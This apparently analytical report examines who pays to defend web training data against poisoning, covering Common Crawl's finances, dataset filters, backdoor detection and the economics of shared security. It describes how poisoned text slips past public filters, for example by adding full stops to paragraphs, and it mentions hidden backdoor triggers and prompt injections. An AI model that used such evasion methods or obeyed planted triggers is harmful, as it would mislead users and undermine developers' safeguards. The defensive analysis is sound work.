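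Owners can also block crawlers entirely, but this keeps legitimate articles out of the dataset along with any poisoned text. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that over 28% of the most actively maintained and important sources in C4, another dataset built from Common Crawl, became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024. If well-run sites block crawlers and neglected ones don't, the average page in a crawl becomes easier to poison.

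A crawl provider can protect itself from tarpits by limiting the number of pages it takes from each site. When Zhang and colleagues ran a crawler on an ordinary test site, it fetched everything in 395 requests. On a test copy of a tarpit called Iocaine, the crawler still had 5,053 addresses waiting when the researchers stopped it at 1,500 requests. A limit saves the provider's bandwidth and keeps junk out of the archive, but it also leaves out some pages from large, legitimate sites.

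Blocking known sources of poison is also cheap, but it misses a lot. Zhang and colleagues traced 564 documents in Common Crawl through Reddit posts, but it had stored another 4,353 from two sites run by Iocaine's developer, and no post in their collection mentioned those sites. A blocklist built from the posts would have missed almost 90% of the total. Poison Fountain is even harder to block because its supporters set up their own websites to pass its text on to crawlers, so the text arrives under the address of an ordinary site. A maintainer can't search for copies of the text either, because the service writes something new for every request.

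Graf and colleagues suggest comparing each page with its previous copy and treating newly added comments as riskier. But about a third of the addresses in a crawl are new and have no previous copy, and most new comments are innocent. A crawl provider could attach a warning to new comments without removing them, which would let each maintainer decide what to do and keep the archive complete for researchers who study spam. The provider would do this work once, and every user of the archive would benefit.

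### What maintainers lose when they filter

A maintainer could block planted comments by removing all comments when it extracts the text. Few crawled pages have a comment section, so the loss would be modest, though nobody has measured what models would fail to learn without the comments. Removing comments would not protect against text that attackers put on pages they own.

General quality filters are much less precise. Zhang and colleagues ran three kinds of text through three public curation pipelines and measured how much of each remained.

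| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain's text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

FineWeb's pipeline removed 87% of the poison, but it also removed 99.7% of the genuine documentation. A single rule, which requires most words in a document to contain a letter, caught most of the poison. Technical manuals break that rule even more often. DCLM's pipeline let through almost no poison, but it kept only one in 500 pages from the raw crawl. Its quality classifier, tested separately, put 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text above the threshold for keeping, compared with 11.2% of real English pages.

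Attackers can adapt to such filters with almost no effort. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the pages of one tarpit without final punctuation, 16.4% of them passed through FineWeb's pipeline. Adding a full stop to each paragraph raised that to 91.9%. Maintainers of open datasets publish their filters, so attackers can test pages against them before posting anything.

Checking whether a page is true would be a better test, but it takes a lot of work. Three researchers read 322 documents from Poison Foundation and agreed almost perfectly on which were defective, scoring 0.92 on the standard scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Six language models given the same instructions scored between 0.16 and 0.57 against the human verdicts, so developers can't yet rely on those models for the job. People can't do it at scale either, because the two FineWeb crawls that the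 team searched contain over 443 million documents, and checking one a minute would take a person about 3,700 working years. Code is more promising, because a maintainer can test automatically whether the functions it calls exist and whether it runs correctly.

Carlini and colleagues also mention trusting a picture and caption only if they appear together on many websites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites, but the maintainer would lose everything that appears only once. Repetition is also weak evidence of honesty, as the widely copied Chinese state news in CulturaX shows.

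A maintainer that filters well improves the data for every developer who uses it, including those who pay nothing. The maintainer gets a better reputation in return, but may have a smaller dataset than its rivals.

### What developers can do before and after training

Developers can repeat all of these filters with more money and better tools, and they can also look for statistical traces of poison. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, effective poison must leave a detectable difference between the clean and the poisoned data. Its test performed about as well as the best existing methods on small sets of labelled images, such as photographs of road signs. But the test needs a source that was clean at some point to compare against. The public web was never clean, though a company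 that labels its own pictures may have such a source.

Esfandiari and colleagues also describe the drawbacks of two alternatives. Differentially private training limits how much a model can learn from any single example, which weakens poison but currently produces worse models. Another detection method comes with a mathematical guarantee but is far too slow to use in practice.

Trial training is cheaper. A developer trains two small models, one with a suspect source and one without, and compares their behaviour. Graf and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters in about nine hours on four machines. The comparison reveals only the behaviours someone thinks to test, and a small model may react differently from a large one, as the conflicting results on model size suggest.

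Developers get some protection from work they do anyway, such as fine-tuning and rewriting web text, though neither removes every kind of poison. Rewriting requires running a model over the entire dataset, but a developer who already does this to improve quality gets the security benefit at no extra cost.

Defences applied after training are less mature. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, concludes that audits of finished models are expensive and may miss small distortions. It also describes deleting parts of a model, or making it "unlearn" selected data, as immature and costly ways to remove learned behaviour. The last resort is full retraining, which for a leading model would take months as well as money, so a developer has good reason to pay for screening first.

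Developers keep more of the benefit of their defences than maintainers do of theirs, because a cleaner model is a better product. Knowledge about poisoning is the exception, because a developer that finds a poisoned website could protect every other developer by publishing its address, and competitors would benefit as much as anyone.

### What is left for the deployer

The garden chain can't inspect the training data, but it can test the chatbot before launch. Ordinary tests would miss a backdoor with an unknown trigger, and slight bias takes many questions to detect. The smallest dose in the brand experiments produced a 2.3-point shift. To distinguish that shift from chance, a tester would have to suspect the right brand and put about 7,400 questions each to the chatbot and a clean model (assuming a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection).

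Monitoring takes staff time and raises privacy questions, because a person or program has to read customers' conversations. It can catch an obvious fault after the first few cases, but a deployer sees only its own customers' conversations, so a rare trigger may never appear in its records. If the deployer reports what it finds to the developer, every other deployer of the same model benefits.

Limiting what the model can do is more dependable, because it doesn't require knowing the trigger. If staff must approve every refund, a hidden phrase can't make the chatbot issue one. Requiring approval slows service and takes more staff time, but it also protects against ordinary mistakes and poisoned search results. Most of the benefit goes to the chain and its customers, so the chain has a strong reason to pay for such limits itself. But these limits don't protect customers who believe a slanted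 answer.

The table sets out who would carry the cost of each defence and who would benefit.

| Party | Defence | Main gap | Main cost | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site owner | Log-ins, posting limits and moderation | Sites that attackers own | Moderation time, fewer comments | The owner's readers and everyone downstream |
| Wikimedia | Random copying order or a one-day hold | Subtle edits, wikis with few moderators | Programming, up to a day's delay | Organisations that train on the copies |
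| Crawl provider | Page limits, blocklists, warnings on new text | Undisclosed sources, pages with no earlier copy | Staff time, some lost pages | The provider and everyone downstream |
| Dataset maintainer | Publishing hashes | Poison already there when the hash is made | Little at first, a full download later | Users who check them |
| Dataset maintainer | Removing comments, quality filters | Fluent text that is false | Genuine pages lost | Every developer who uses the dataset |
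| Model developer | Checking hashes | Poison already there when the hash was made | 62% of available images in one dataset | The developer and its customers |
| Model developer | Signed records and public logs | Poison from an accurately recorded source | Staff time, disclosure of sources | Deployers and investigators |
| Model developer | Screening, trial training, fine-tuning | Unknown triggers, small distortions | Computing, sometimes a weaker model | The developer and its customers |
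| Deployer | Testing, monitoring, limits on actions | Unknown triggers, slanted answers | Staff time, slower service | The deployer and its customers |

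## Who pays for the data and its defence today?

Common Crawl supplies most or all of the text in several major training datasets. It spent $1.33 million in 2024, according to its newest public tax return, as reproduced by the data service Siviq. The return has no line for security or data screening, although the largest item, $488,261 for consulting, might include some of either.

### Common Crawl's accounts

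Gil Elbaz, an entrepreneur who had sold a company to Google, founded Common Crawl in 2007 and still chairs it. *Setting the Record Straight*, by its executive director, Skrenta (2025), says the Elbaz family's foundation supported Common Crawl "almost entirely" for over fifteen years. By one reading of the tax filings, the foundation gave about $4 million between 2007 and 2022, and the only other donor, Microsoft, gave $155,000.

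AI companies began contributing to the Commoncrawl Foundation in 2023. The table draws on the foundation's *Form 990-PF* for that year, its 2024 return, and, for 2022, Grantable's grant-tracking page *Commoncrawl Foundation*.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | $451,447 | $1,297,813 | $1,467,641 |
| From the Elbaz foundation | $450,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| From OpenAI and Anthropic together | none | $500,000 | $500,000 |
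| Total spending | $170,140 | $600,149 | $1,326,638 |

OpenAI and Anthropic each gave $250,000 a year, and together they provided 39% of all gifts in 2023 and 34% in 2024. The Schmidt Foundation also gave $250,000 in 2024. The Allen Institute for AI, which makes Dolma, gave $25,000 in 2023, and Hugging Face, which makes FineWeb, gave the same amount in 2024. Both datasets draw on the archive. Microsoft gave $20,000. Neither Google nor Meta appears among the named donors for either year, though both have trained models on filtered versions of the archive.

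The $500,000 that OpenAI and Anthropic gave Common Crawl equalled 83% of its spending in 2023 and 38% in 2024. In cash terms, that makes it hard to defend Skrenta's description of the AI companies' donations as "a small fraction of our overall operating needs". But the accounts leave out a large gift in kind. Common Crawl paid only $68,728 for web hosting in 2024, although its archive exceeds 9 petabytes (9 million gigabytes). According to *Common Crawl Foundation*, a profile by the web archive association IIPC, Common Crawl belongs to Amazon's Open Data Sponsorship Program, which covers storage for public datasets. At two cents per gigabyte a month, storing 9 petabytes would cost about $2.2 million a year. If that estimate is roughly right, Amazon contributes more than all the cash donors combined, and the $500,000 falls to about 14% of 2024 costs including storage. The storage bill would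 also explain why Skrenta told *The Atlantic*, as reported by the marketing news site PPC Land, that running Common Crawl costs "millions of dollars".

Common Crawl is small even with this help. It had three employees when Baack (2024) studied it for the Mozilla Foundation in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*. In 2024 it paid a full-time director, a full-time chief technology officer, a part-time finance chief, a programme manager and several contractors. Its *Our Team* page now lists twelve people as "staff and volunteers" without separating the two.

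Without the money from OpenAI and Anthropic, Common Crawl would have run about $359,000 short in 2024. Its reserves of $1.47 million could cover a gap of that size for about four years. Common Crawl could therefore keep the archive open if both companies stopped giving, but it would struggle to pay for new work such as screening. Five engineers, each paid the technology chief's salary of $173,283, would cost about $866,000 a year, or 65% of Common Crawl's 2024 spending.

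### Why old copies keep their poison

Common Crawl stores pages in WARC files, a standard format for web archives. Each file holds many pages in sequence, and a separate index records where each page begins and its length. Removing a page would shift everything after it, the index would point to the wrong places, and any hash of the old file would no longer match. Skrenta says Common Crawl cannot edit the files after publication "without breaking their integrity".

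When a publisher asks for a page to be removed, Common Crawl leaves it out of later crawls and hides it from its public search tools. The page stays in the old files, which anyone can still download, and in the copies developers already have. PPC Land reports that, according to the storage system's logs, nobody has changed a content file since 2016.

Copyright disputes show how hard it can be for outsiders to tell what Common Crawl has removed. In July 2024 the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers, asked Common Crawl to remove its members' work. In December Common Crawl's lawyer replied that "approximately 50% of this content has been removed", and other publishers heard figures of 70% and 80%. Skrenta did not explain to *The Atlantic* where those percentages came from. A maintainer who hears that Common Crawl has removed a poisoned page should therefore check its own copy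 of the data.

Researchers can repeat each other's work only if an archive's data stays the same, and an intruder can't quietly alter a file that nobody can edit. But keeping the archive fixed means every user has to remove poison separately. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* counts more than 50 training datasets built from Common Crawl's archive, with tens of millions of downloads in total.

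Common Crawl could make the clean-up cheaper by publishing a list of known poisoned pages so that users can delete them. It could model the list on the registry of legal opt-out requests it already publishes. Someone would still have to find the pages and keep the list current.

### Does Common Crawl look for poison?

There is no public sign that Common Crawl screens its data for poison. No post on its blog from mid-2025 to November 2026 has a title or summary about such screening. *Q2 2026 Update* (Skrenta, 2026) lists the priorities as neglected languages, openness and scientific research, and does not mention poisoning.

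Common Crawl has a long-standing policy of leaving hate speech in its archive, because people studying hate speech need it. Skrenta told Baack that it is "sort of up to the downstream user to do content classification". The same argument applies to poison, since researchers building detectors need examples. When *The Atlantic* asked whether Common Crawl would require developers to credit the archive, which would help outsiders trace its use, Skrenta answered, "We can't police that whole thing."

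Spam is the only case in which Baack found staff intervening by hand. They watch for networks of junk pages that trap the crawler, as tarpits do.

Common Crawl also gets some protection from the way it chooses pages. It takes more pages from websites with higher harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily a crawler can reach a site by following links from others. A site that links directly to yours adds 1 to your score, one two links away adds ½, and one three links away adds ⅓. Common Crawl's crawl engineer chose this measure partly because it resists spam better than the alternatives. An attacker who sets up a new site that nobody links to will probably get few pages into the archive, at no extra cost to Common Crawl. The ranking doesn't stop planted comments, because a comment on a popular site benefits from that site's score.

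Common Crawl has shown that it could search for malicious text. Its *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 files that website owners had written for AI systems to read, looking for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to hijack a model that reads it. Search Engine Journal reports that ten files matched the strictest test. Four were genuine, all planted to make a point, and the other six were mostly documentation that quoted suspicious text to explain it. People could check ten matches by hand, but a similar false-alarm rate across 2 billion ordinary pages would produce about 20,000 false matches. A search like this would also miss subtle poison, which has no telltale wording.

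### LAION, FineWeb and Dolma

LAION's finances are much harder to see. It is a registered association in Germany, where such groups generally do not have to publish their accounts, and its yearly budget does not appear to be public. LAION says it is funded by donations and public research grants. Volunteers did much of the work on LAION-5B, and Hugging Face, Stability AI and a company called Doodlebot provided computing. Stability AI had a direct interest in the dataset because its Stable Diffusion image generator was trained on part of it.

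LAION does not appear to have said what the eight-month repair of LAION-5B cost, or to run any continuing search for poison.

Hugging Face, the company that produces FineWeb, runs the main website where developers share models and datasets, and sells computing and business accounts. It does not publish a budget for FineWeb, but the team behind the dataset estimated that its experiments to find which filters produced better models took 80,000 hours on H100 chips, a processor widely used for AI. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is about $160,000 in computing, plus salaries. Hugging Face gives the dataset away and gains attention and users for its site.

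The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, has far more money than Common Crawl or LAION. In August 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia committed $77 million, and the US government $75 million, to an Ai2-led project to build open models for science. This money pays for much more than Dolma, and there is no public breakdown of what Ai2 spends on cleaning web data. Even so, Nvidia's commitment is 154 times what OpenAI and Anthropic together gave Common Crawl in a year. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who trains a model, so it benefits from open models whoever builds them.

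The published descriptions of FineWeb and Dolma cover quality, duplication and some kinds of harmful content. Neither maintainer appears to report a dedicated check for deliberate poisoning.

### Wikipedia's volunteers and its traffic bill

Unpaid editors do most of the work of protecting Wikipedia from vandalism. Their time is the largest contribution to keeping this data clean, but no account shows what it is worth.

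The Wikimedia Foundation pays for the servers, the software and the staff who support the editors. It has much more money than the other non-profits that supply web data. In the year to June 2024 it spent about $178 million, including about $3 million on internet hosting. Most of the money came from donations. The foundation publishes its tax returns every year with a commentary (Wikimedia Foundation, 2026).

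Developers add to these costs when they crawl the site instead of using the monthly copies. The foundation reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used to download images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, mainly because of automated programs. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic, because they also request obscure pages that few people visit, which the main data centres have to supply. When many people want the same article, the foundation can serve it more cheaply from a stored copy in a nearby data centre.

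Some large companies pay the foundation for faster and more convenient access to its data, but anyone may still take the content for free. Donors who gave money for an encyclopedia are therefore paying part of the cost of collecting training data.

### How these sums compare with a developer's income

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. At about $128,000 a minute, two minutes of revenue would cover Anthropic's yearly gift to Common Crawl, and a little over ten would cover Common Crawl's entire 2024 spending. Less than seven minutes would pay for the hypothetical team of five screening engineers.

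The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, which made its recorded gifts when it was a much smaller company. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, less than a tenth of the latest figure, and it had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. Common Crawl's return for 2025 is not yet public, so Anthropic may also have given more since. Still, a leading developer could easily afford to fund a screening team at Common Crawl. The weak results of current filters give some reason to doubt that such a team would catch enough poison to be worth $866,000 a year.

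### What developers disclose about their own screening

Developers may already spend far more than this on cleaning data internally, but outsiders can't tell. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, a safety report from 2025, the company removed duplicates and used classifiers to filter the training data. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, also from 2025, describes filters for quality, personal information and harmful material such as sexual content involving minors. Neither card mentions a search for planted text or reports how much data was removed or what the work cost. No leading developer appears to have published what it spends on defending web data against poisoning.

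Developers may defend against poisoning without saying so, since describing their filters in detail would help attackers get around them. Anthropic's staff also took part in the backdoor experiments, so the company knows about the risk. But a maintainer deciding how much to spend on defence can't know which attacks the developers downstream will catch anyway.

Older evidence suggests that many developers relied on other people's filtering. Baack reviewed 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023. At least 30 had trained on a filtered version of Common Crawl, and most of their developers used a version made by someone else. The popular versions used simple, general-purpose filters, which often targeted pornography or leftover menu text and were not designed to stop an attacker.

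### Research, datasets and tools

A developer accused of giving too little could fairly reply that donations are only part of its contribution. Companies have released data and tools that cost much more than $250,000 to make, and have paid staff to study the weaknesses of data that everyone uses:

- Google published C4, one of the most widely used filtered versions of Common Crawl. Its researchers also helped to add hash checking to img2dataset.
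- IBM supplied labels that rate the quality and topic of pages in Common Crawl's archive, so users can filter pages without building their own classifier.
- Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, studied how to filter harmful content from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. All five researchers worked at Microsoft.
- Google's security staff searched Common Crawl for prompt injections. According to a summary in daily.dev's *AI threats in the wild*, most of what they found was crude or harmless, but malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

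The reply is persuasive, especially in Google's case, since Google would look like a pure free rider if only cash counted. The searches for prompt injections also show a benefit of keeping the archive open, because any company can inspect it at its own expense and share the results.

But companies choose these projects to suit their own needs, and little of the work targets poisoning. Quality labels and filters for harmful content were built for other problems, and C4's pipeline let through about half of the text from Poison Fountain. Research papers and datasets are also mostly one-off efforts, while attackers can change their methods every month.

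## Why would the parties spend too little if left alone?

Anthropic could pay for a small screening team at Common Crawl with a few minutes' revenue, yet there is no public sign that any developer has paid for one. Economists who study computer security can explain this without assuming that anyone is careless. In *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore (2006) argue that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does, and that a system is especially likely to fail when the person guarding it isn't harmed by the failure.

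One of their examples is antivirus software. Around 2000, a typical virus used the computers it infected to attack the website of a company such as Microsoft. A computer owner might well have spent $20 to protect their own hard disk, but not to protect Microsoft. The owner of the gardening website is in a similar position. It makes sense for them to pay for moderation that keeps spam away from readers, but not for additional moderation that would help only AI companies.

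### How much should one developer spend?

Removing a risk completely usually costs more than it saves, so some risk is worth accepting. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a single firm should spend if it considers only its own losses. The firm's net benefit is

[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

where z is the amount it spends on extra security and v is the chance that an attack would succeed if it spent nothing extra. S(z, v) is the chance that remains after it spends z, and L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attacks. The firm should keep spending until one more dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar:

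−S′(z, v) × L = 1

S′ is the change in the attack's chance of success for each extra dollar. It is negative because spending makes success less likely.

The developer in the earlier example has a 2% yearly chance of losing $10 million to a backdoor, an expected loss of $200,000. If screening follows one of the curves Gordon and Loeb studied, S = v/(αz + 1), where α measures how productive the spending is, and the first $50,000 halves the risk, then $50,000 is the best amount to spend. It reduces the expected loss by $100,000, while a second $50,000 would reduce it by only another $33,000.

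If the same backdoor would also cost the developer's customers an expected $600,000 a year, the total expected loss would be $800,000, and the same formula would give $150,000 as the best amount for everyone together. If the developer would not have to compensate its customers, it would still spend only $50,000, because the extra screening would mostly save them money. Screening and the remaining losses would then cost everyone a total of $450,000 a year, compared with $350,000 if the developer spent $150,000.

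For two families of curves relating security spending to the chance of a breach, Gordon and Loeb proved that a firm should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss. A developer that leaves some poison in its data may therefore be spending the right amount. The 37% ceiling assumes no start-up costs, and with other curves the best amount to spend can reach 50% of the expected loss or more. A filter for shared web data is a single investment that protects several sets of information with related risks, a case Gordon and Loeb did not model.

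They also found that some information may be too exposed to be worth protecting. In an example from the second family of curves, with L at $400,000, spending was worthwhile only if an attack's initial chance of success was between about 10% and 70%. Above that range, each dollar reduced the risk too little. A developer who thinks the open web is that exposed could reasonably stop screening it and buy licensed text instead, which would not protect anyone still using the crawl.

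### When protection depends on several parties

For shared defences, the result depends on how the parties' efforts combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares three ways they can combine, which Anderson and Moore illustrate with a medieval city. In the table, X is the protection everyone gets, x₁ is the first party's effort, and n is the number of parties.

| Type | Formula | In a medieval city |
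|---|---|---|
| Total effort | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | A war of attrition, in which every citizen's effort counts |
| Weakest link | X = the smallest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | A siege, with each family guarding one stretch of wall |
| Best single effort | X = the largest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | Single combat between two champions |

The economist Hal Varian used these types to work out who would do the work. In the model that Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, sets out, party i expects to receive

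P(X) × bᵢ − cᵢ × xᵢ

Each party i chooses its own effort, which costs it cᵢ per unit, and gains bᵢ if the system works. The system works with probability P(X).

When protection depends on the parties' total effort, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost (bᵢ/cᵢ) does all the work and the others free ride. That party stops when more effort would cost it more than it gains, even though the others would still benefit, so there is always too little protection. The work may also fall to a party that does it less efficiently. A crawl provider could check a page once for everybody, but a large developer may end up checking it at greater cost because it has more to gain from a clean page.

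The result is the same when only the best single effort counts. In the weakest-link case, the party with the lowest ratio sets the level of effort for everyone, because nobody gains by doing more than the party that does least.

When protection depends on total effort and all the parties are alike, Varian shows that the amount of protection stays the same as more of them join, while the amount worth having rises. Each new developer that trains on Common Crawl's archive would therefore widen the gap between the two. When protection depends on the weakest link, meaning the party that does least, identical parties can reach the best level without outside help if each expects the others to act. Hirshleifer likewise found that the shortage is milder for weakest-link defences and worse when the best single effort counts.

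Laboratory experiments support this ranking. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) report that their results strongly confirmed the theory for all three types. They also note that people free ride far less than traditional theory predicts, so Varian's account of one payer and many free riders is best read as a tendency. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both gave money to Common Crawl, though either could have left the other to pay.

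The order in which the parties act also matters. Varian shows that a party that moves first can do nothing and leave the work to whoever comes next. Skrenta's remark that classifying content is up to the "downstream user" fits this pattern. If one party is going to do nothing, it is better for the party with less to gain to move first, because the party with more to gain will then do more of the work. Site owners and crawl providers have less to gain than developers and act before them, so the existing order is the less harmful one. But a developer that cleans only its private copy of the data doesn't protect anyone else.

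### A screening service that nobody buys

Suppose a service screens each new crawl for poison and publishes the results. It costs $6 million a year and saves each of ten developers $1 million. These figures are invented, but the problem they illustrate is common.

| | Ten equal developers | One large, nine small |
|---|---|---|
| Saving for the largest developer | $1 million | $7 million |
| Saving for all ten | $10 million | $16 million |
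| Cost of the service | $6 million | $6 million |
| Net gain for all ten together | $4 million | $10 million |
| Net result for the largest if it pays alone | −$5 million | +$1 million |

With ten equal developers, the service is worth having, but any developer that paid for it alone would lose $5 million. If all ten split the bill, each would pay $600,000 and come out $400,000 ahead. A developer that stayed out while the other nine paid would come out $1 million ahead. Paying would still be worthwhile if only seven split the bill, so each developer can hope to be one of the three that don't pay.

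If one developer saves $7 million, it buys the service alone and comes out $1 million ahead. The other nine pay nothing and save $9 million between them. This is a good outcome, but it depends on what the large developer needs. Suppose that covering another fifty languages would cost $2 million more, and would save the large developer $1 million and each small one $300,000. The extra coverage would save $3.7 million in total, but the large developer would turn it down because it would lose $1 million.

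### Hashes, where three parties act and one gains

Publishing and checking hashes is a weakest-link defence. Suppose publishing them costs the maintainer $1,000, building and supporting the check costs the toolmaker $1,000, and discarding images that don't match costs the developer $2,000 in lost data. The developer avoids $10,000 in expected losses, but only if all three do their part.

| Party | Cost | Gain | Result without payments | Result if the developer pays the others $1,500 each |
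|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | $1,000 | $0 | −$1,000 | +$500 |
| Toolmaker | $1,000 | $0 | −$1,000 | +$500 |
| Developer | $2,000 | $10,000 | +$8,000 | +$5,000 |
| All three | $4,000 | $10,000 | +$6,000 | +$6,000 |

Without payments, the maintainer and the toolmaker would each lose money by doing the work, so neither does it and the developer gets nothing. Paying each of them more than $1,000 would change their minds, and the developer would still gain if the two payments totalled less than $8,000. The developer should pay only after both have done the work, since the hashes are useless to it unless someone builds the check. Either supplier could also hold out for most of the developer's gain, because the defence needs both of them.

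Three parties could probably settle this over a few emails. If the developer's stake were instead split among 1,000 small users, each would avoid $10 in losses and give up $2 worth of images. A payment of slightly more than $2 from each would satisfy the maintainer and the toolmaker. But each user would have only $8 to gain, which is less than an hour of negotiating would cost. The maintainer doesn't know who most of the users are, and anyone who refuses to pay can still use the hashes once they are public.

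Carlini and colleagues got past the first obstacle by doing much of the suppliers' work for them, but they couldn't remove the cost to users.

Anderson and Moore describe how some security technologies avoid this problem. SSH and IPsec, two methods of protecting network connections, spread because each company that installed them benefited at once, whatever other companies did. More secure versions of the internet's address and routing systems were harder to introduce because many organisations had to adopt them. Hashes might spread as SSH did if maintainers had their own reasons to make them. LAION's removal of suspected child abuse images was such a benefit, because it did not depend on anyone else checking the hashes.

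### When one dirty dataset spoils the others

Developers often combine data from several sources, so cleaning one source may leave them exposed through another. Kunreuther and Heal studied this kind of problem in *Interdependent Security* (2003) and found that, over a wide range of costs and risks, either everyone invests in protection or no one does.

Their main example is two airlines deciding whether to screen luggage. An unscreened bag checked in with an airline may explode on one of its planes, with probability p. A bag that the other airline failed to screen may be transferred to it and explode, with probability q. An explosion costs L and screening costs c. If the other airline screens its bags, screening is worthwhile when

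c < p × L

If the other airline doesn't, the condition is harder to meet:

c < p × (1 − q) × L

When c falls between the two limits, each airline will screen only if it expects the other to do so. Kunreuther and Heal give an example with p = 0.2, q = 0.1, L = 1,000 and c = 185. If both airlines screen, each pays 185. If neither does, each has an expected loss of 280, but an airline that began screening alone would raise its total expected cost to 285.

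A bomb can destroy only one plane, but a computer virus can spread to every machine on a network. Poisoned data is more like the virus, because everyone who downloads the dataset gets the same copy. In Kunreuther and Heal's version for computer networks, protecting one machine when nobody else protects theirs is worth

p × (1 − q)^(n−1) × L

where n is the number of machines and q is now the chance that an unprotected machine infects another. As n grows, the value of protecting one's own machine falls towards zero.

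Suppose five developers each publish a dataset and all five train on the whole collection. Each dataset has a 10% chance of containing a working backdoor unless its publisher spends $800,000 to clean it, and a backdoor costs each developer $10 million however many datasets contain one. If nobody cleans, each developer has a 41% chance of a backdoor and an expected loss of about $4.1 million. If everyone cleans, each pays only $800,000. But a developer that cleaned alone would spend $800,000 to reduce its own expected loss by only $656,000, so it wouldn't clean.

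A small group could change this. Once two of the five clean their datasets, cleaning is worth $810,000 to each of the others, and they all follow. In *Interdependent Security: A General Model*, Heal and Kunreuther call the smallest group that can do this the minimum critical coalition, and show that no other way of moving everyone to the better outcome is cheaper than starting with this group. Whether such a group exists for web data depends on how often developers share sources and how well cleaning works, and neither is known well enough to calculate the group's size.

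Kunreuther and Heal contrast this with vaccination. If everyone around you is vaccinated, you have less reason to get vaccinated yourself. A public screening service would have a similar effect, because each additional contributor would give the next developer less reason to contribute.

### Sorting the real defences

Few of the defences available for web data fit one type perfectly. Comment moderation, for example, falls between total effort and the weakest link, because an attacker can avoid well-moderated websites and post on neglected ones. *From weakest-link to best-shot: Correction* (Hirshleifer, 1985) gives a formula for such cases:

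X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

One way to combine the parties' efforts is to rank them from smallest to largest, multiply each by a weight, w, and add the results. If every weight is 1, the sum is total effort. If the smallest effort has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, the sum is the smallest effort, which is the weakest-link case. For comments, the weights would fall gradually from the smallest effort to the largest, so extra moderation would do more good on a neglected site than on a carefully moderated one.

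| Defence | Closest type | Likely result without coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Moderating comments | Between total effort and weakest link | Attackers move to neglected sites |
| Safer default settings in WordPress | Best single effort | WordPress's developers act if their own users want less spam |
| Random copying order or a one-day hold at Wikimedia | Best single effort | Little happens, because Wikimedia's readers gain almost nothing |
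| Finding and listing poisoned pages | Total effort | The party with most to gain does most of the searching |
| A better public filter | Best single effort | One organisation builds it for its own needs and others copy it |
| Hashes and signed records | Weakest link | The party with least to gain sets the level |
| Cleaning every dataset in a shared collection | Interdependent security | Everyone cleans or nobody does |
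| A developer's private screening | Not shared | The developer spends up to its own gain |
| A deployer's limits on what a model can do | Mostly not shared | The deployer spends up to its own gain |

Joint funding looks most promising for searches, filters and changes at Wikimedia, because money given to one organisation can protect everyone. It would do less for hashes, because even if a grant pays a maintainer to publish them, users can still leave the check turned off.

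### Buyers cannot see whether anyone screened the data

Customers could in principle correct part of the shortage by paying more for models trained on screened data, but they can't tell which models those are. Anderson and Moore compare the software market to the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. In his example, a town has 50 good cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones, known as lemons, worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. Buyers might offer the average, $1,500, but no owner of a good car would sell at that price. Only the lemons remain for sale, and the price drops to about $1,000.

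The garden-centre chain has the same problem when it chooses a model for its chatbot. Suppose screening would cost a developer $1 million and be worth $2,000 to each of 1,000 deployers, or $2 million in total. If the deployers could verify the screening, the developer could charge for it and make a profit. They can't, because a backdoored model does as well as a clean one on ordinary tests. A rival could skip the screening, claim to have done it and charge less, so the developer has only its own reasons to screen.

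The seller of a car knows whether it is a lemon, but Anderson and Moore note that software vendors often don't know how secure their own products are. A model developer may not know whether its model has been poisoned, even after an honest search. If it published its spending on screening, buyers would learn how hard it had tried but not whether it had succeeded.

*Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (Ahnert, Brolley and colleagues, 2022) adds an attacker who exploits this ignorance. In the model, firms such as banks choose how much to spend on security and what fees to charge, and clients decide which firm to use. The attacker chooses how hard to attack and how to divide the damage between the firm and its clients. If clients can't see the spending, firms have little reason to protect them, so the attacker targets the clients.

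Something similar could happen with poisoned data. Developers have a strong reason to prevent attacks that make a model worse at everything, because those attacks hurt the developers themselves. Attacks that slant answers about a government or a brand mainly hurt readers and may not reduce sales. If the same logic applies, developers left to themselves will defend better against damage to their own products than against slanted answers. The comparison is loose, because Ahnert and colleagues modelled theft and disruption at financial firms and did not test their model on real attacks.

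In Ahnert and colleagues' model, a trusted rating would let firms advertise good security, so the attacker would aim less at clients and more at the firms themselves. Spending would rise, but not to the level clients would pay for if they could observe it directly. They find that a compulsory minimum standard, or making firms liable for clients' losses, would close the gap.

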